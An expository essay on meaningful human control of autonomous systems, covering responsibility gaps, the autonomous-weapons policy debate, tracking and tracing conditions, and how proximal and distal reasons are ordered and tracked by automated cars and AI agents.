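# Proximal and Distal Reasons in Human Control of Autonomous Systems

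## Human control and what it means to track a reason

When a car steers right on a motorway, its driver can usually give several reasons for the turn. She wants to take the next exit so that she can get home in time for an early night and do her job well the next day. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) use this example in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* to argue that each of these reasons correctly explains the same movement of the car. Philosophers of action call a reason proximal when it is close to the action in time and narrow in content, like the immediate intention to steer right. A distal reason is further from the action and broader. It may be a plan for the evening, a commitment that comes with a job, a value, or a rule that a society sets for everyone on the road.

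The distinction has become important in the study of autonomous systems, machines that carry out tasks with little or no human intervention. If software steers a car and a person chooses only the destination, it is not obvious that she controls the car. One group of philosophers and engineers, many of them at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, holds that people control such a machine only if its behaviour responds to human reasons. Strictly, a reason is a consideration for or against an action, but writers on human control also use the word for intentions, plans, values and norms. They often do not distinguish what moves a person to act from what in fact counts in favour of acting.

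### Responsibility gaps

The simplest way to keep people in control of a machine is to put someone "in the loop" who must approve what it does or can at least stop it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that this is not enough. In one of their cases, an army uses an autonomous weapon whose programmers know very well how limited it is but assume that the commanders will decide when to use it. The commanders accept that the decision is theirs, but they have had too little training and overestimate the weapon.

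Suppose the weapon then kills civilians by mistake. The programmers understood the weapon but did not see its use as their concern, while the commanders took responsibility for something they did not understand. People were involved at every stage, yet it is hard to find one who could fairly be blamed. The philosopher Andreas Matthias named this kind of situation the responsibility gap in 2004.

Adding another person to the loop may not help. An operator whose only task is to push a button when a light goes on affects the outcome, but she has neither the information nor the options to make a decision. Someone else may be able to influence one part of the process but not the part that matters morally. A government cannot close the gap by decree either. Some kinds of legal liability require only a causal link between a person and a harm, but criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge,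 intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that if the law simply declares the operator guilty of whatever the machine does, the result may be unfair to the operator and hard to enforce in court.

Machine learning makes these problems worse. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, note that a system that learns from data can behave in ways nobody can predict precisely, and that even its programmer may be unable to explain a given decision. These systems also affect people who never chose to deal with them, such as a pedestrian on the pavement beside an automated car.

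### Where the phrase came from

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the dispute over autonomous weapons. An early use is in *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper in which the British non-governmental organisation Article 36 examined the UK government's position. Ministers had promised parliament that weapons would always remain under human control, but a Ministry of Defence doctrine note was less firm. It described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, and added that letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensor data would be "only a small technical step".

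Article 36 replied that setting some parameters of a mission is not sufficient control, because somebody always does that, even for a fully autonomous weapon. It wanted human control over each attack. The operator and the planners should know about the target area, why the system had suggested a particular object, what the mission was for, and what the immediate and longer-term effects would be. A person should have to take a positive step to start the attack, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack should answer for the outcome. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) said that control has to be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to. The information it listed in 2013 already covered much more than the moment of firing, including the purpose of the mission and its later consequences.

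The phrase spread quickly and became less precise. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, from the UN's institute for disarmament research (UNIDIR), observed that people were dropping the words "over individual attacks", which made it unclear whether they wanted control over the weapon, its critical functions or each use of it. Australia has called the phrase vague and open to differing interpretations, according to a United Nations meeting transcript. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), which contains draft rules that a UN group of government experts has been negotiating, instead uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) treats the two wordings as alternatives and puts more weight on how the rules describe the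 control than on what they call it.

The older phrase is still in official use, for instance in the full title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross. The latest round of negotiations ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a pledge to develop rules within two years, but left open whether those rules will be legally binding, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

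### The philosophical account

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote that policy-makers and engineers had agreed on a principle of human control without a theory of what it meant, so nobody could derive laws or design rules from it. They looked for the theory in the philosophy of free will, where "control" has long been a technical term.

Their source is the account of moral responsibility that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they hold that people can be responsible for what they do even if their actions have ordinary causes. A compatibilist judges responsibility by the quality of the process that leads to the action, and a device can be part of that process. If responsibility depended instead on a special human power to escape causation, handing any decision to a device might be enough to remove it.

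Fischer and Ravizza call the control that responsibility requires "guidance control", and it has two conditions. First, the process that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that in a broad enough range of circumstances, a person acting from it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and would do so. A man with agoraphobia who sees that somebody in the street needs his help, but still cannot leave the house, fails this condition because the reason does not affect what he does. Second, the process must be the person's own, in the sense that she has taken responsibility for it. Someone who settles a serious matter by tossing a coin has taken responsibility for that method and cannot blame the coin afterwards, but someone acting under brainwashing has not taken responsibility for the process behind the action.

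Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend both conditions, responsiveness to reasons and ownership, from a single mind to one or more people acting through a machine. They call the extended conditions tracking and tracing, respectively. A system is under meaningful human control only if it meets both.

### Tracking

A system tracks a reason if its behaviour changes as the reason changes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the term "track" from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that knowledge has to vary with the facts. In an example they adapt, a tennis fan leaves the room during a Wimbledon final between Federer and Nadal. While she is away, it starts to rain and the broadcaster switches to a recording of last year's final between the same players. She comes back, sees Federer about to win, turns off the television and concludes that he is champion. Play resumes and he does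 win. Her belief is true and she had good grounds for it, but she does not know that he won, because she would have believed it even if he had lost.

For a system to be under human control, its behaviour has to vary with both the facts and people's reasons. A targeting system should report children at the target if, and only if, there are children there. If its report changes the commander's reasons for attacking, its behaviour has to change too. This condition holds no matter how many layers of software and machinery lie between the person and the effect.

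This gives a counterfactual test of whether the behaviour would change if the reason changed and everything else stayed the same. For example, a driver on an empty street intends to slow down, so she presses the brake pedal and the car slows. If she had intended to drive on, with the street, the speed and the condition of the car unchanged, she would not have pressed the pedal and the car would have kept its speed. The car therefore tracks her intention to brake. If a faulty sensor had been about to slow the car at that spot anyway, the car would have slowed in both cases, and only the second case would have revealed that her intention made no difference.

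A good result on one occasion does little to show that a system is tracking the right reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error. It was detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Testing must also check that behaviour stays the same when only irrelevant things change. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury should move with the temperature of the room and stay still when only the humidity varies.

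A machine can pass the test without understanding anything, as a brake pedal does. Someone must still decide how much reliability is enough and over what range of circumstances, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven let that threshold depend on the purpose. Passing shows only that the machine tracks the reason the tester varied. A brake pedal that tracks the intention to brake gives no evidence either way about whether the car tracks the driver's wish to get home alive.

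### Tracing

Tracing concerns the people involved. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to control what he does when he crashes, but his responsibility traces back to his earlier choice to drink, knowing that he would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this idea to the whole chain of designers, commanders and users. At least one person in the chain must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and its possible effects. The same person must also be in a position to see that others may justly hold them responsible for the system.

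The words "that same person" matter most. In the case of the programmers and commanders, the army as a whole had both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, but no single person had both. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe the same split in cars that switch between manual and automated driving. The manufacturer knows the software's limits and shifts responsibility to the driver through the terms and conditions. The driver accepts it but overestimates both the car and her own ability to take over in time.

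Tracing also creates duties before anything goes wrong. An airline pilot who will have to rely on an automatic collision-avoidance system ought to check beforehand, or have others check, that it will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he could have checked and did not, a later collision may trace back to that failure. The system's designers must not make such a check impossible or unduly difficult. These duties can demand a great deal of one person. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general would have to weigh before using an autonomous weapon, including whether it can comply with the laws of war in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can currently do this just because a procedure requires it.

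A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. Imagine a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for that reason, to gain an advantage. The weapon responds to her reasons, and she understands it and is plainly culpable. On this account, the attack is under meaningful human control even though it is a crime.

### What counts as the system

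These authors use "system" to mean the device together with the people who use and supervise it, its physical surroundings, and the laws and institutions around it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe a driving system as including drivers, vehicles, traffic lights, roads and traffic rules. Lights and rules are part of the system because they carry the intentions of the people who designed or enacted them, so a car that stops at a red light is responding to human reasons even if its passenger would rather keep going.

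The wide definition allows more ways to improve control. If an automated car cannot deal safely with cyclists, engineers can try to improve the car, but a city can also give automated vehicles a separate lane so that they don't encounter cyclists. Training and licensing also count as ways to improve control. The definition is also relevant to a debate about weapons. Peter Asaro and Mary Ellen O'Connell hold that a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Mark Roorda holds that humans can exercise control earlier, through the targeting procedures that NATO commanders follow before they launch anything. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the person in control need not be near the event in space or time, but they reject his assumption that existing procedures are good enough, for the reason shown by Saxon's list.

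Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also use the wide definition to answer the objection that no machine can recognise reasons and the conflicts between them. They reply that the device need not do so by itself if people elsewhere in the system can, or if a clever design has built in the right response. That is a fair answer, but it makes the theory harder to apply, because anyone assessing a car must also assess a road network and a legal code. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews work on defence, driving and healthcare and finds that the concept still gives too little explicit guidance for practice.

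The 2018 account requires a system to track human reasons but deliberately leaves open whose reasons those must be. A system may sometimes ignore its operator and still be under meaningful human control if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of someone else in the chain, such as a designer or a legislator. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that an automated car should follow all the traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not one driver's private interpretation of them. They acknowledge that "relevant" is a moral term here. Two people could agree about how a car would behave in every possible situation and still disagree about whether it is under control, because they disagree about whose reasons it ought to follow.

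Mecacci and Santoni de Sio feared that a vague idea of relevance would lead designers to make arbitrary choices, so they proposed ordering reasons on a "proximity scale" by how closely each one influences what the system does. But the driver who wants to go home, the company that built her car and the legislature that wrote the traffic code may all have reasons that bear on the same right turn, and somebody still has to decide which reasons the car should follow when they conflict.

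## How reasons are ordered by distance from an action

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio took the idea that some reasons lie closer to an action than others from the philosophy of action, which studies what it is to do something for a reason. The philosophers they drew on wanted to explain human behaviour. Some of them used distance to mean time, while others used it to mean the way one purpose can contain another. The proximity scale combines the two meanings, so its usefulness depends on how often both put reasons in the same order.

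### Anscombe's chain of purposes

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe begins with three uses of the word "intention". A person can have an intention for the future, such as going to the cinema tonight. She can do something intentionally, such as opening a door. She can also act with a further intention, like a burglar who enters a flat to steal. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, who supply these examples, interpret the three uses as different distances from the action, because an intention may come before an action, accompany it or coincide with it.

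Anscombe looked for what the three uses have in common. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) explains, she thought it implausible that the word had three senses. She also saw no sharp difference between "I am doing A" and "I am going to do A" as answers to the question "Why are you doing B?" Someone cracking eggs can explain why by saying either that she is making an omelette or that she is going to make one.

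A later passage in the book is closer to the proximity scale. A man moves his arm up and down to work a pump. He pumps to refill a house's water supply, and he refills it to poison the people who live there. Anscombe orders these descriptions from A to D, so that each gives the intention with which he does what the previous one describes. Poisoning the household is his intention in refilling the supply, and also in pumping and moving his arm. He performs one action, and each further "Why?" is answered by a wider description of it. Someone planning the crime would go through the descriptions in reverse, from the end to the means, as Thompson (1998) notes in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*.

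The chain ends when the man says what is desirable about the thing he wants, because there is then no further use in asking what he wants it for. For Anscombe, people reason practically when what they want lies "at a distance from the particular action". The chain is an order among the man's reasons. He may never have spelled it out to himself, and Anscombe does not claim that all four descriptions pass through his mind.

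### The accordion effect

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio connect this nesting of reasons with the "accordion effect", in which one can stretch or squeeze the description of an action like an accordion, depending on how many reasons one includes. Fockner (2013) explains in *What is the accordion effect?* that the name comes from Joel Feinberg, who published it in a 1965 essay that he revised in 1970. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio credit the phrase to the American philosopher Donald Davidson, who also used it.

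The original idea also differed in that it extended the description of an action to its effects, whether or not the agent had a reason to cause them. Suppose Peter opens a door and startles Paul, who has a heart attack and dies. We can say that Peter opened the door, that he startled Paul, or that he killed him. Each description includes more of the effects than the one before, but Peter had no reason to kill Paul and may not have known that Paul was there. For Davidson, an agent causes whatever his actions cause. Feinberg's version is narrower, because it applies only when the language has a verb whose meaning includes the effect, as "kill" includes causing a death. English has no such verb for causing an accident by running a red light.

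Neither version of the accordion effect puts reasons in order. A driver who wakes the child in the back seat by turning right has woken the child, but that does not explain why she turned. Likewise, if the man at the pump knows the water is poisoned but has no wish to harm anyone, and says he was only doing his job, poisoning the household is still an effect of his pumping but no longer explains why he pumps. Anscombe's chain provides the order of purposes that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio need. Feinberg introduced the accordion to show how sentences about actions ascribe responsibility, so it has more to do with who answers for a machine than with which reasons the machine follows.

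### Plans and norms

Millgram (2026) writes in *The Intention of Intention* that Anscombe's book is mainly an account of doing something on purpose. Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, starts instead with intentions for the future. He distinguishes a future-directed intention, such as to start the car later today, from a present-directed intention to start it now. Future-directed intentions are usually parts of larger plans, which people make because they have to coordinate their activities over time and with what others do.

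A person's intentions, unlike her desires, should fit together into one plan that she could carry out if her beliefs about the world were true. Bratman can want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper, while knowing that there is no time for both, but it would be irrational for him to intend both. In a later book, Bratman (1987) adds that people tend not to reconsider their intentions and tend to keep their other intentions consistent with them. A driver who has decided to be home by six does not reconsider at every junction, and she cannot also intend to have dinner at half past five in a town two hours away.

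This resistance has limits. Makowski (2016), in *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*, argues that Bratman's norm of stability should be supplemented by what he calls plasticity, to cover cases in which people abandon a plan without reconsidering it. A plan can also fail because its owner forgets it. Bratman might intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home but doubt that he will, because he knows he goes into "automatic pilot" once he is on his bicycle. He would presumably still steer and brake normally as he rode past the shop.

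In Bratman's best-known example, a man plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and gets a reward for hitting the target in either. He knows that the games are linked and will shut down if both targets are about to be hit. He hits the first target through skill, and so intentionally. If this meant that he had intended to hit it, he must also have intended to hit the second, since he was trying equally hard at both. It would be irrational to hold two intentions that he knew could not both succeed, but trying for both targets was a sensible way to win the reward. Bratman concludes that a person can do something intentionally without having intended exactly that. An observer who saw only the man's hands could easily credit him with the wrong intention, and so could a machine that inferred his reasons from his movements.

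The words "proximal" and "distal" come from the philosopher Alfred Mele. In a 1992 passage quoted by Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, he uses "proximal" for intentions that concern the "specious present", the short stretch of time people experience as now. "Distal" intentions concern a future that is not immediate. Mele therefore distinguishes the two by time, regardless of how narrow or broad the intentions are.

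Drawing on a 1975 article by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also count rules and norms as reasons for action, insofar as they coordinate and structure people's more immediate intentions as plans do. This extends the order beyond any one person. The driver made the plan to go home, but she did not plan the speed limit, which would apply to her even if she had never thought about it.

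### Michon's three levels of driving

Traffic psychology has a similar ordering. John Michon's 1985 model divides driving into strategic planning, tactical manoeuvring and operational control. Choosing to drive home by the motorway is strategic, overtaking a lorry is tactical, and turning the steering wheel is operational. Each level coordinates and constrains the one below it.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio match the strategic level of Michon's model with Bratman's future-directed intentions, noting that both Michon and Bratman speak of "plans", and the operational level with intentions for the present. They do not think it matters that Michon has three levels and Bratman only two kinds of intention, because the models serve different aims and both divide a continuous range.

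They do not adopt Michon's model as a theory of control, because its conditions for control would be too weak. An agent would control a car to the extent that the car responds to the agent's plans, manoeuvres or operations. Someone who only types in a destination would control the car, even though she does not understand how the car carries out her plan. The software would also count as a controller, since the car responds to its operations, but software cannot bear moral or legal responsibility for a crash. The model also covers only the driver's own tasks, so it has no level for traffic law or for the interests of people outside the car.

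### How the proximity scale works

Intentions to steer, brake or accelerate are at the near end of the proximity scale and usually cannot be broken down into simpler reasons. The intention to take a certain road is further out, because it involves braking, turning at a crossroads and accelerating again. The plan to drive home is further out still, because it includes many such intentions. Norms and values are at the far end. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio hold that the more complex reasons affect behaviour only through the nearer ones, as when a speed limit slows a car because its driver decides to brake.

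| Reason | Example | Michon's level | Typical holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate intention | Brake now | Operational | Driver |
| Intention to carry out a manoeuvre | Overtake the lorry | Tactical | Driver |
| Plan | Drive home | Strategic | Driver or passenger |
| Norm | Keep to the speed limit | None | Government |
| Value | Protect human life | None | Society as a whole |

The table sorts reasons into rows for convenience, but any number of other reasons can fall between braking now and driving home, such as slowing down for the junction, leaving the motorway or avoiding the town centre. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio therefore treat the scale as continuous and let analysts divide it into as many classes as a case requires. They keep a few classes mainly because these make it easier to connect reasons with the people who hold them.

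Whether a reason is proximal or distal depends on its position relative to other reasons, not on a fixed length of time before the action. When a person acts, her most immediate intention comes just before the movement or coincides with it, but a machine may respond much later. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio imagine a vehicle on Mars that faithfully follows the intention of somebody on Earth to steer it away from a crater, but with a delay of around 14 minutes. If she decided on the day's route 24 hours before she sent the steering command, the delay puts both reasons 14 minutes further from the vehicle's response. They are still 24 hours apart, and the intention to steer is still the nearer one.

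This works only if the delay is the same for every reason. Suppose engineers had programmed the vehicle with a general rule to stay off steep slopes. The vehicle could apply that rule at once, while the operator's precise command was still on its way from Earth. A broad reason would then affect the vehicle sooner than a narrow one.

The last column of the table shows why the scale matters for control. Drivers and other users typically hold the reasons closest to a car's behaviour, while a government expresses more distant ones through laws and regulations. Companies, societies and states can hold reasons too, so several parties may control the same car at once. An investigator who finds out which reasons a car responds to also learns who controls it, or could.

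The typical pattern has many exceptions. A police officer who signals a driver to stop acts for the state, but her reason is as immediate as the driver's intention to brake. A train passenger wants to arrive at a certain time but has no intentions about speed or braking. On a train or in a taxi, the driver has those intentions. In an automated car, the software computes the planned path from the destination, so perhaps nobody has intentions about speed, braking or individual turns, though the passenger still has a reason for the journey.

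### When time and breadth disagree

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that time and complexity determine how proximal a reason is. At one point they call their scale a two-dimensional space, but they then speak of a single proximity value for each reason and do not explain how to work it out from time and complexity. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, restate time and complexity as temporal and semantic distance. They add that the distinction between proximal and distal reasons is independent of the distinction between what moves a person to act and what in fact counts in favour of acting.

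Using a single value for a reason's distance from an action causes no problem as long as reasons further in the future are also broader. For example, a woman steers right to leave the motorway, get home, sleep early and work well the next day. Each purpose lies further in the future than the last and involves more of her life.

But a remote reason can be very narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a plan to blink at three tomorrow afternoon, an intention that needs no preparation. For a driver, the equivalent might be deciding on Monday to reverse into a particular parking bay on Friday. Brozzo (2021), in *Against the Distinction Between Intentions for the Future and Intentions for the Present*, gives a more everyday example. She intends to drink the cup of tea on her desk when she has finished editing her article. The editing may take a while, but her intention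 is still about that one cup.

An immediate reason can also be broad. Brozzo borrows an example from Mele in which Wilma sees a baby leaning out of a fourth-storey window and is certain that he will fall. She starts running at once, intending to save him, and works out how on the way. Her intention is proximal in Mele's sense, although its content is still vague.

Ordering reasons by time can give a different result from ordering them by breadth, most clearly in the case of values. When a child runs into the road, a driver brakes because she does not want to hurt anyone. Concern for human life is one of the broadest reasons a person can have, so by breadth it is far from the action. Yet it bears on what she does at that moment, which places it next to the intention to brake in time. Baum and colleagues count the norm of keeping unpublished work confidential among the distal reasons, but that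 norm also applies at the moment when somebody is about to send a manuscript.

"Time" can also mean several different intervals. In the Mars example, it is the interval between forming an intention and the vehicle moving. In Mele's definition, it is the interval between having an intention and the time of the intended action. The woman on the motorway has purposes that lie after the turn, in the evening and the next day. Other reasons concern the past, as in Anscombe's example of a man who kills somebody for having killed his brother. A rule of the road has no date, except perhaps the day it became law, and an older speed limit is not a more distal reason than a newer one.

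Even on one of these measures, a reason's distance from an action can change while its content stays the same. Discussing his video games, Bratman says he may begin the day with intentions for later, which become intentions for the present when the time comes and remain part of his plan for the day. Brozzo makes a similar point about someone who intends to raise her arm in ten minutes. Ten minutes later she intends to raise it now, and Brozzo considers this the same intention, provided she has kept track of the time.

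Broad intentions also last throughout the action. Brozzo takes an example from the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy in which someone decides on Monday to swim the English Channel on Tuesday morning. His intention must persist for the whole swim, because without it he would have no reason to keep swimming and would climb into the boat with his friends.

### Ordering by content alone

Brozzo argues against the view that people have two kinds of intention, one for planning an action and one for carrying it out. She attributes versions of it to Bratman, Mele and the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie, among others. Pacherie, who also uses the terms "distal" and "proximal", holds that the intentions that carry out an action must refer to things at hand, such as "that rock". Brozzo replies that someone can leave the house to buy groceries before she has chosen a shop or a route, so a broad intention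 is enough to start an action. Pacherie does accept that planning continues after an action begins, and that a person can fill in the details at any time.

Brozzo proposes to drop the division between intentions for the future and intentions for the present, and to order intentions by their content instead. An intention to do one thing lies above an intention to do another if and only if one can do the first by doing the second. For example, a swimmer crosses the Channel by swimming round an obstacle, among other things, and gets round the obstacle by doing the breaststroke. The intention to get round the obstacle lies below the intention to cross the Channel and above the intention to do the breaststroke, and it makes no sense to ask whether it is really for the future or for the present. Like Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, Brozzo treats the range as continuous and holds that only relative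 position matters, but Brozzo treats time as a separate question.

The order of a person's reasons also separates commitments that look the same from outside. Suppose one person intends to go to a concert and decides to take a horse-drawn carriage, while another intends to go by carriage or not at all. Both take the carriage, but if it breaks down, the first will look for another way to get there and the second will go home. Similarly, if the motorway is closed, an autonomous car would need information about whether its passenger wanted to get home by any route or only by that road.

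Ordering by content works well for plans, where a driver gets home by leaving the motorway and leaves the motorway by steering right. It works less well for norms and values, which Mecacci and Santoni de Sio added to go beyond Michon. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone walking home intends not to be hit by a car, but it is hard to name any action that the walker is thereby on the way to performing. Similarly, a driver cannot fulfil an intention to hurt nobody by completing some manoeuvre, because the intention limits every manoeuvre she makes until the journey is over. A legislature that passes a speed limit is also not carrying out a larger version of the driver's plan.

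### What a single scale loses

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio define proximity by how closely a reason influences behaviour, and in a machine this can order reasons differently from either time or breadth. Suppose a manufacturer programs a car to cut engine power at the legal speed limit. The law then affects the car whether or not the driver intends to slow down, although laws are among the broadest reasons on the scale. The engineer's intention that the car should cut its power at that speed is arguably a nearer reason, standing between the law and the car's behaviour. But the engineer may have formed this intention years before the journey, so it is narrow in content and remote in time.

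The difficulty comes partly from how the scale uses its sources. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio themselves stress that for Anscombe, intentions matter because they make sense of behaviour, not because of their role in causing it. In her chain, a wider purpose explains more of what the man at the pump is doing. We cannot infer from this how many steps lie between that purpose and the movement of his arm, let alone between a law and the wheels of a car.

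When remoteness in time and breadth rank two reasons differently, it is unclear which reason is more distal. Monday's decision to use a certain parking bay on Friday is more remote in time than concern for a child who is in the road now, but the concern for the child is broader. One could still define a reason as more distal than another if it is greater on one measure and at least equal on the other. This definition gives a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked. It would rank the plan to get home as more distal than the intention to steer, as everyone expects, but it would not rank the parking decision against the concern for the child. That is a problem for the two-rule algorithm that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio build on their scale, because the algorithm has to determine which of two conflicting reasons is more distal.

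The same ambiguity affects the claim that a system can respond well to proximal reasons while failing distal ones. One car might keep to an arrival time its owner set a week ago but pass a cyclist too closely. Another might give every cyclist enough room but take its passenger to the wrong town after a long detour. Both fail to track a distal reason, but the first car misses a broad reason that applies now, while the second loses a narrow one over time. To tell these failures apart, an engineer would have to vary one measure at a time. She could instruct a car to use the same parking bay five minutes ahead and then five days ahead, and separately compare how it handles a narrow instruction and a broad one that both apply at once.

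## Why distal reasons are harder to track

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio discuss "dual-mode" vehicles, which switch between manual and automated driving. Such a car steers right when its driver means to steer right and slows down when she means to brake. It drives itself when she selects automated mode and returns control when she touches the wheel or the pedals. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say the car could largely satisfy the tracking condition if these intentions were the only reasons that mattered. But the driver also wants to arrive safely, and a car can carry out all of these intentions without responding to that wish.

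Baum and colleagues call this an asymmetry: "proximal tracking can be impeccable while distal tracking fails". In their example, a self-driving car slows, merges and gives way to pedestrians at the right moments, but fails to follow its driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

The two versions set different standards for proximal tracking. In the dual-mode car, the proximal reasons are the driver's intentions, which reach the car through its controls, so a vintage car would respond to them just as well. Baum and colleagues also count reasons that arise from the traffic, such as a pedestrian about to cross, whether or not the driver has seen him. A car needs sensors and software to respond to those reasons.

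A vintage car cannot respond to its driver's plan to get home, but it doesn't need to, because she acts on the plan herself, for example by taking the exit that leads home. When software takes over the steering and braking without also connecting them to her plan, the result is what Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call a control gap. The driver no longer carries out her general intentions herself, and the car does not always respond to them.

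### Independence, difficulty and frequency

The word "asymmetry" can refer to three different claims. The first is that a system that tracks proximal reasons does not necessarily track distal ones. The second is that it is harder to build a system that tracks distal reasons. The third is that systems in use fail to track distal reasons more often than proximal ones.

Each claim needs a different kind of evidence. One coherent case, even an imaginary one, is enough to establish independence. The claim about difficulty depends on the state of engineering, so it could be true in one decade and false in the next. To establish frequency, someone has to decide what counts as a failure and then count the failures.

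Mecacci and Santoni de Sio write that designing a car to carry out a general plan, such as driving home safely, is "far more complex and full of variables" than designing it to respond to proximal reasons. The dual-mode cars of 2019 already drove long distances efficiently and made complex decisions, but they responded to plans less reliably than to immediate intentions. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio thought that closing this gap would require better automation, and they concluded that more human intervention does not always mean more human control.

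In this sentence, Baum and colleagues claim only that distal tracking can fail, so the claim is about independence. But they add that the asymmetry is "sharper still" for AI agents, software that plans and carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Independence has no degrees, because tracking one kind of reason either guarantees tracking the other or it doesn't. "Sharper" must therefore mean that distal tracking is harder for agents, fails more often, or has worse consequences when it fails. Baum and colleagues explain why we should expect such failures, but they do not count any.

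Independence is compatible with the idea, also from Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, that distal reasons affect behaviour only through more proximal ones. A car that follows every proximal intention perfectly will carry out the plan behind them as long as somebody keeps turning the plan into the right intentions. A driver who has fallen asleep still has a plan to get home but forms no intention to brake, so the car has nothing to follow.

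### Reasons that nobody states

Proximal reasons have their own controls. A brake pedal turns one narrow intention into a signal whose meaning engineers decided long ago, but a car has no equivalent control for a distal reason such as getting home safely. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio describe these controls but don't use them to explain why distal reasons are harder to track. Still, one can easily infer from their description that a machine will respond better to reasons that somebody enters into it.

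In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) gives the example of a passenger who plans to be home in time for a football match. The passenger also wants to get there safely, without sharp turns at high speed, but would hardly think to say so. Software given only the deadline might well choose the sharp turns.

People leave such things out because they tend to give only as much information as their listener needs, a maxim described by the philosopher Paul Grice. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how well AI models advise people living under severe constraints, refers to this maxim. An undocumented refugee may ask how to treat a burn without mentioning that her legal status limits her options. Her message may still contain clues, since an elaborate workaround for a simple problem suggests that the obvious solution is unavailable. She has omitted a fact about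 her life, but people omit values for the same reason. They are less likely to mention something the more they take it for granted, and they take few things for granted as much as the wish to stay alive.

Some tests measure how well AI models handle requirements that users leave unstated. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models 205 scenarios in which a simple request came with unstated requirements, for example about privacy, accessibility or the risk of a catastrophe. A model could discover the requirements by exploring a simulated environment. As of February 2026, the best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios, though newer models may do better. To show that the scenarios are hard because the requirements are unstated, one would also need the pass rate when the user states them all.

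*NormAct* (2026) tested three AI planners on ordinary tasks in scenes where an unspoken social norm applied. Without prompting, the planners did not follow the norms reliably. Information about the scene helped them more than a list of general norms did, which suggests that their main problem was recognising when a norm applied rather than ignorance of the norms.

However, whether people state a reason does not depend only on how distal it is. A passenger types in her destination, which is a fairly distal reason, and governments publish their speed limits. But a driver never tells the car how gently to brake at the next corner, which is about as proximal as a reason can be. If distal reasons were harder to track only because people leave them unstated, the distinction that mattered would be between stated and unstated reasons, and people could remove the difficulty by stating more of them.

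Baum and colleagues argue that a person's plans, values and commitments do not form a finite list, and they doubt that anyone could state them fully. Some come with a job, and she may never have put them into words. She may discover a commitment only when she sees a machine act against it, in which case she could not have stated it beforehand.

### Many ways to carry out one plan

An instruction to brake now leaves a car's software little to decide, but an instruction to drive home leaves it to choose the route, the speed and every turn. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not explain in detail why this freedom makes distal reasons harder to design for, but it creates two difficulties.

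A tester can find out within a second whether a car responds to the brake pedal, but testing whether it is tracking a plan takes longer. Suppose the passenger decides to go to a bar instead of going home, and both are along the same motorway. For the next twenty minutes, the car should carry on exactly as before. A tester who looked for a change in behaviour during that time would find none, and might wrongly conclude that the car was not tracking the passenger's plan.

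Mistakes in tracking distal reasons are also harder to learn from. An engineer knows which response to correct when a car brakes late, but if the passenger gets home an hour late, the mistake could have been the choice of motorway, the choice of exit or a detour that looked sensible at the time. A journey with ten junctions and two options at each has 1,024 possible routes, and the arrival time alone does not show which choice was bad.

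But the same freedom also makes it easier to recover from mistakes in carrying out a plan. A car that misses its exit can take the next one and still get its passenger home, whereas a car that brakes too late may be unable to correct the error. Having many ways to carry out a plan therefore supports the claim that distal reasons are harder to track, but it also gives some reason to expect fewer distal failures.

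Kozlovski raises a problem that better software might not solve. To track reasons, a system has to identify the relevant ones, weigh them and choose an action, but the weighing often fails to single out a best action. Kozlovski takes an example from Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they are not equally good either. If they were equally good, a small rise in lawyers' pay would make law the better choice, and it usually doesn't.

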